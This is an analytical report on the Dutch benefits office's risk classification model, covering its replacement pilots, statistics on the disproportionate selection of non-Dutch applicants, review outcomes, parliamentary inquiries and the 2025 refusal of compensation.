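The office began developing a replacement, the "treatment choice model" (*behandelkeuzemodel*), in 2020. Its design met some of Amnesty's demands. The model did not learn from past cases, and its indicators had no variable weights. An application qualified for review if it met at least one criterion, such as three changes of rent in quick succession. Reviewers knew why an application had been selected and told the applicant.

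The state secretary told parliament that a pilot had covered 500 housing benefit applications. According to internal notes in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025), it had actually covered only 150. Applicants and reviewers liked the openness, but the office had not analysed the criteria statistically.

A second pilot, called IGB-Huur, followed in 2024. The office selected 2,400 housing benefit cases over seven months, two-thirds using nine criteria and one-third at random. The random sample let analysts check whether the criteria found more errors than random selection did, and helped them test for bias. Civil servants had warned that people might have to repay money because of a selection that later turned out to be discriminatory. They offered the state secretary milder options, such as reviewing cases without changing payments, but the office ran the pilot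 in full, with an evaluation halfway.

Nationality was not among the criteria. Even so, by the halfway evaluation, people without Dutch nationality made up 24% of the selected cases, compared with 14% of all housing benefit recipients. They were almost twice as likely as Dutch recipients to be selected. Young people and single people without children were also over-represented. The office could not yet tell whether there was a valid reason for this. It continued the pilot but postponed the final awards for all 2,400 cases so that it could still undo corrections.

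This result supports Amnesty's concern about proxies, but it also shows that a ban on them would be hard to apply. It is sensible to check whether a tenant and a landlord report different rents, even if such discrepancies correlate with nationality, and the office could discover that correlation only by measuring it.

By May 2025 the office had cut the nine criteria to two: whether the applicant owned the rented home, and whether someone with a relationship to the applicant lived at the same address but was missing from the application. Both criteria turned up more errors than the random sample, and the Ministerie van Financiën reported no disproportionate selection of any group. A human rights assessment with experts from Utrecht University found no high risks. The office planned to start using the model in June 2025 and to continue selecting some cases at random.

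### The call for a halt in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling and limit its further spread. This goes beyond Amnesty's demands, which targeted particular inputs and types of system. The commission defines data-driven profiling as selecting and categorising citizens by shared characteristics or behaviour derived from data, a definition that would cover even the reduced housing benefit model. It wants the government to check people at random, or check everyone, instead.

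Its reasons, which partly repeat Amnesty's, are that the law sets too few limits, that models reproduce earlier selective enforcement, and that citizens often do not know the government is profiling them. The public register of algorithms that Amnesty had asked for now exists, but it is incomplete and registration is voluntary. There is still disagreement about a ban. In a working group on national standards for profiling, the majority held that indirect distinctions by race could in theory be justified, while Amnesty and two other organisations argued that in practice they never are in government risk profiling.

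The commission also argues that governments often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks. The housing benefit pilot partly supports this, since only two of the nine criteria had proved effective by May 2025, with two more still under analysis. But those two did work better than random selection. Selecting only at random would leave more errors unnoticed until the office reclaimed the money, because at the old rate of about 365 childcare reviews a month, it would reach fewer than one household in a hundred each year. The commission's fallback position is easier to defend: a government that continues profiling must show that it has no discriminatory effects. The office could not have shown that for the old model, because it had reviewed too few randomly selected cases.

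In 2024 parliament adopted a motion against ruling out risk-based checks in advance. In June 2026, however, Beckerman asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme repeated its call in its final report that month, and the interior minister said that the cabinet would respond to both reports together.

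## Whom the model selected and what happened to them

Amnesty and the data protection authority judged the model without knowing how many people it had sent to manual review, or who they were. The benefits office, now a separate service called Dienst Toeslagen, published the first figures in April 2022.

### The people under review

Dienst Toeslagen's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* identified about 92,000 reviews from 2014 to 2019 that had followed a high risk score, based on a search of the office's main system. Of these, 66,000 were for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit, and together they covered some 79,000 people. The analysts compared the people under review with everyone who received the same benefit, using one run from the middle of each year from 2015 to 2019. They left out 2013 because its records were too incomplete, and they could recover only the totals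 for 2014.

People without Dutch nationality made up 21% of those selected for childcare benefit, but only 4% of recipients. For housing benefit, the figures were 31% and 7%. To compare the chances of selection, one can divide each group's share of the selected by its share of recipients, and then divide the result for foreign recipients by the result for Dutch ones:

(21 / 4) ÷ (79 / 96) ≈ 6.4

A foreign recipient of childcare benefit was about 6.4 times as likely to face a review as a Dutch one. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true ratio could be from about 5.5 to 7.5. For housing benefit, the ratio was about 6.

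These ratios may overstate the effect of the scoring. The office reviewed only new applications and changes, but the analysts compared the selected group with all recipients. If foreign recipients applied or reported changes more often than Dutch ones, part of the gap arose before the model scored anyone.

In all, about 20,000 people without Dutch nationality went through a review, about 17,000 of them for housing benefit, which the data protection authority had not investigated.

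The selected group also stood out for low incomes and single parenthood. Applicants selected for childcare benefit earned €14,948 a year on average, compared with €38,485 among all recipients, and 23% had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients. They had no more children than other recipients but claimed far more hours of care. In the housing benefit group, 42% had entered a rent divisible by ten, compared with 6% of recipients. The office probably used that indicator because applicants who enter a round figure may not have copied it from the contract.

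### After the nationality indicator had gone

In November 2019, an advisory committee on the benefits system asked who was at the top of the childcare ranking. The office took the 1,000 highest scores from one month of 2019, at least two months after it had removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model. The last column below shows the same calculation as above for those figures.

| Characteristic | 1,000 highest scores | Everyone else | Relative likelihood of a top-1,000 score |
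|---|---|---|---|
| No Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% | 5.7 |
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% | 59 |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% | 41 |
| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% | 44 |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% | 3.1 |

The gap remained after the indicator was removed, and the row on cities helps to explain why. According to Dienst Toeslagen, the model had no indicator for where an applicant lived, yet residents of the four largest cities were three times as likely as others to reach the top 1,000. A group can be over-represented even without its own indicator if its members more often have other characteristics that raise the score.

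Another indicator, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, was closely connected with migration. The numbers had a median age of 2 years in the group selected for childcare benefit, compared with 28 years among all recipients. Applicants are adults, so a number that new usually belongs to someone who has recently moved to the Netherlands. The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) acknowledged to parliament that the indicator could be linked to nationality, and informed the data protection authority.

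The indicator was not just a substitute for nationality, however. If half of the selected group had a number no more than two years old and only 21% lacked Dutch nationality, at least 29% were Dutch nationals with a new number. Some may have come from the Dutch Caribbean, but 29% is surprisingly high. Missing or incorrect dates might explain part of that figure. Dienst Toeslagen does not discuss the discrepancy.

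None of these figures isolates the effect of nationality. Foreign applicants may have been poorer or more often single than Dutch ones, in which case the model would have selected many of them even without using nationality. Dienst Toeslagen published a separate average for each indicator, so readers cannot compare, for example, Dutch and foreign single parents with the same income.

Like the ministry, Dienst Toeslagen considers it impossible to isolate the effect of any one indicator. It adds that the selected people differed from other recipients in many ways, so a selected person would probably still have been in the highest-risk group if one indicator had had a different value. That may be true of most of them, but group averages cannot show that it is true of people just above the cut-off.

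### What the reviews led to

In January 2024 the benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, published the results of the reviews in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. Of the 26,054 childcare reviews, 39% led to the benefit being stopped, 24% to a reduction, 30% to no change and 7% to an increase. The results for housing benefit were similar.

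The average childcare benefit before review was €9,971 a year, and reviewers cut it by an average of €4,488. In one in ten reviews, the parent lost more than €14,000. After 3,085 of the childcare reviews, the office labelled the parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could rule out a personal payment plan. It is unclear how many of these labels resulted from the review itself.

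The childcare reviews ended in a lower benefit or none in 63% of cases. This figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because a stopped benefit did not always mean that the parent had no right to it. Reviewers sent 18,306 letters asking for evidence and received no documents in reply to 7,946 of them. By law, the office had to send a reminder if the reply was missing or incomplete, and could stop the benefit only after the deadline in that reminder had passed.

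Dienst Toeslagen employees examined a sample of files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, published in December 2024. The sample included 100 files in which a reviewer had stopped childcare benefit after the model selected the application. In 88 of the 100, the parent had not replied or had replied incompletely, and only six of those 88 had received a reminder. Thirty of the 100 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 21 of them succeeded.

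Most of these benefits therefore ended because the office lacked documents. Some parents may have had nothing to send because they were not entitled to the benefit. Others may have missed the letter, or sent documents that the office lost. The strict rules add to the uncertainty, because a reviewer could cancel a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall. In the full data, at least 2,900 of the 10,181 stopped benefits still led to a positive final award for that year. In some of these cases, the reviewer may have stopped the benefit only for the remaining months.

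The 63% also can't be compared with a rate for randomly chosen benefits. Reviewers might have cut many of those too under such strict rules, but the office had reviewed too few of them to find out. In 9,679 childcare reviews, the office held back a new benefit or an increase from people whose applications were in order, then left the amount unchanged or raised it.

### Whether selection led to harsher treatment

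The December 2024 study was mainly meant to find out whether reviewers had treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. Employees who had never handled the model's cases recorded what reviewers had done in 1,200 of them and in 1,200 comparison cases, half for each benefit. Two professors supervised the work.

For childcare benefit, the comparison group was parents whom the office had checked because they claimed large amounts. Staff treated the two groups similarly. When a reply was missing or incomplete, they sent a reminder in 71 of 221 model cases, but in only 14 of 197 comparison cases. They also telephoned slightly more often in the model cases. But they more often flagged applicants in the model cases for manual review of every later change (233 times out of 600, against 186), though this seldom led to another request for evidence. Dienst Toeslagen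 concluded that there was no sign of harsher treatment.

The housing benefit comparison failed because staff had flagged the people in the comparison group during an earlier check, so the office often already had their documents. It had requested evidence in only 12 of those 600 cases, compared with 423 of the 600 cases the model selected.

For the childcare comparison, the researchers also drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and raised benefits from both groups. This let them compare the steps that reviewers took, but not how often a review ended in a stopped benefit, which mattered most to the parent. They chose not to judge whether the model should have selected someone or whether the reviewer's decision was correct.

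Reviewers checked both groups under the same strict rules. A parent whom the model selected might otherwise not have been checked that month, so the harm from selection includes all the harm the review caused them, even if reviewers treated others just as badly. The supervising professors warned that the office may have been unnecessarily harsh towards all the groups.

The study found no references to nationality in the files and concluded that it had played no part in the reviews. This is weak evidence, since reviewers could look up an applicant's nationality without writing it down.

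### Risk scores in other investigations

In December 2021 the finance ministry told parliament that the office had not used the model in organised-fraud investigations. The ministry withdrew that statement in April 2022, after questions from journalists. A screening team that assessed tips about abuse, and helped decide whether to open such investigations, had added the model's risk scores to its assessments. The office had also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections with other public bodies, and in its own inquiries into people named in connection with terrorist financing. It kept using scores from the model's final run for these last two purposes until July 2020, more than seven months after that run.

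The ministry then hired the accountancy firm PwC and summarised its findings for parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023). PwC found no sign that the office had shared scores with other organisations or with the rest of the Tax Administration. Analysts had also supplied scores on request within the office, but nobody had kept a record, so PwC could not establish how often.

PwC found that the scores were used in six organised-fraud investigations that went ahead. In three they helped to justify opening the case, in one they were a stated reason for opening it, and in two they were among the criteria for testing a sample of people. Records of the consequences are incomplete. In one case, the office investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. In another, between 12 and 63 people lost a benefit.

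For the joint inspections, the office selected 107 addresses at least partly because of their risk scores, 56 of them for that reason alone. Benefits later changed at 11 of the 107. There were far more ordinary reviews (92,000), but for these inspections the office treated a score meant to estimate the chance of an error as a reason to suspect fraud.

### The human rights institute and the parliamentary inquiry

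The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the benefits office in 2022. The Ministerie van Financiën (2024) cites the institute's work and the data protection authority's fine as confirmation that the office's use of algorithms had gone wrong. The ministry infers that safeguards were too weak and that individual applicants may have suffered direct or indirect discrimination.

A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reached firmer conclusions in February 2024. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary, the committee found that the model had violated the rights to equal treatment and privacy and had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation. The committee criticised the office for not correcting for bias, for spreading unlawfully processed data and scores, and for confusing the risk of errors with the risk of fraud. It also found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators.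 This last finding is harder to assess, because training removed indicators that failed to separate "correct" from "incorrect" cases, but those labels were unreliable.

The committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked. In January 2025 two MPs asked for one last attempt to find out why the office had used indicators related to nationality or origin. Two state secretaries replied in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025) that they strongly doubted a new investigation would find anything. They quoted the committee's statement that the inputs, the model and the results of its runs were missing.

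It may still be possible to measure the effect of using nationality, though the office's reasons for using it may well be impossible to establish. The data protection authority had obtained eight scorecards, and Dienst Toeslagen had used five runs for its own analysis in 2022. If one of those runs can be matched to its scorecard, analysts could recalculate the scores with every applicant counted as Dutch and see who falls below the cut-off. The state secretaries' letter does not mention this possibility.

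### The model's share in the scandal

Dienst Toeslagen counted 5,439 recognised victims of the childcare benefits scandal among the 80,009 people the model selected, or about 7%. Recognised victims are parents whom the state's redress organisation has accepted as wronged. If the model had been central to the scandal, many of the people it selected should be among them. Both totals count people twice if the model selected them for both benefits, and some of the recognitions were provisional.

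That percentage is misleadingly low, because three-quarters of the people selected were housing benefit applicants and the scandal was about childcare benefit. Of the 20,022 childcare benefit applicants the model selected, 4,451 (22%) were recognised victims of the scandal.

Parents selected through other checks, however, were recognised as victims about as often. In the December 2024 study, 146 of 500 parents in the childcare model group were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. These figures exclude files chosen for the study because the parent was a recognised victim. This suggests that most of the harm came from the strict handling after selection, however the office had picked the parent.

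Most victims also seem to have come to the office's attention by some route other than the model. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed compensation for additional damage on top of the standard redress, according to the Ministerie van Financiën (2026). The 5,439 would be 29% of that number. For many other victims the standard redress was enough, so the model's share of all victims is probably well below 29%. The redress organisation may have recognised more of the selected people since January 2024, which would raise the share somewhat.

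Even for these parents, the overlap does not prove that the model's selection caused the harm, because the office may have selected a parent through the model in one year and wronged them after a different check in another. Recognition is also an inexact measure of wrongdoing. If a parent said that a letter had never arrived and the redress organisation could not find a copy, it accepted the parent's account. In 2024 officials learned of a record of letters sent and replies received, which might have affected some of those assessments, but the ministry decided not to reopen them.

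Organised-fraud investigations were more central to the redress scheme. In 2020, the state based its general compensation policy on the compensation for parents in those investigations, then applied it to others whom the office had treated with bias, judged too strictly or wrongly labelled as grossly negligent. The model's scores are known to have played a role in six investigations, which connects the model to that part of the scandal but does not make it the main cause.

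### The decision on compensation

Amnesty had called for compensation for parents whom the model selected partly because they were not Dutch. In April 2022 the government promised to examine whether people should receive something for the use of the model, but then postponed its answer until after PwC's report and the study of the reviews. In an internal note of February 2025, included in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Tekenversie Stand van zakenbrief Dienst Toeslagen* (2025), officials asked the state secretary for a view and pointed out that the Tax Administration had already arranged payments related to FSV, its register of fraud signals.

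On 2 July 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) told parliament that it saw no reason for further measures. Its letter closes the file with the question of compensation still open, though it does not use that word. The ministry gave three grounds: nobody could determine the effect of a single indicator such as nationality, PwC had found no structural use of the scores outside the office's regular supervision, and reviewers had not treated the selected people more harshly than others.

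These grounds are not conclusive. Under the first, the office's poor records count against the people it discriminated against. The third concerns what happened after selection, but the data protection authority had found the selection itself discriminatory. Nobody can say which foreign applicants would have escaped review if they had been Dutch, which is a practical argument against individual payments. But the state could have paid all of them, about 20,000 people, a modest fixed sum without knowing this.

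Parents whom the office wronged after the model selected them can still receive compensation through the general redress scheme, but for most the deadline to claim additional damage was 31 March 2026.
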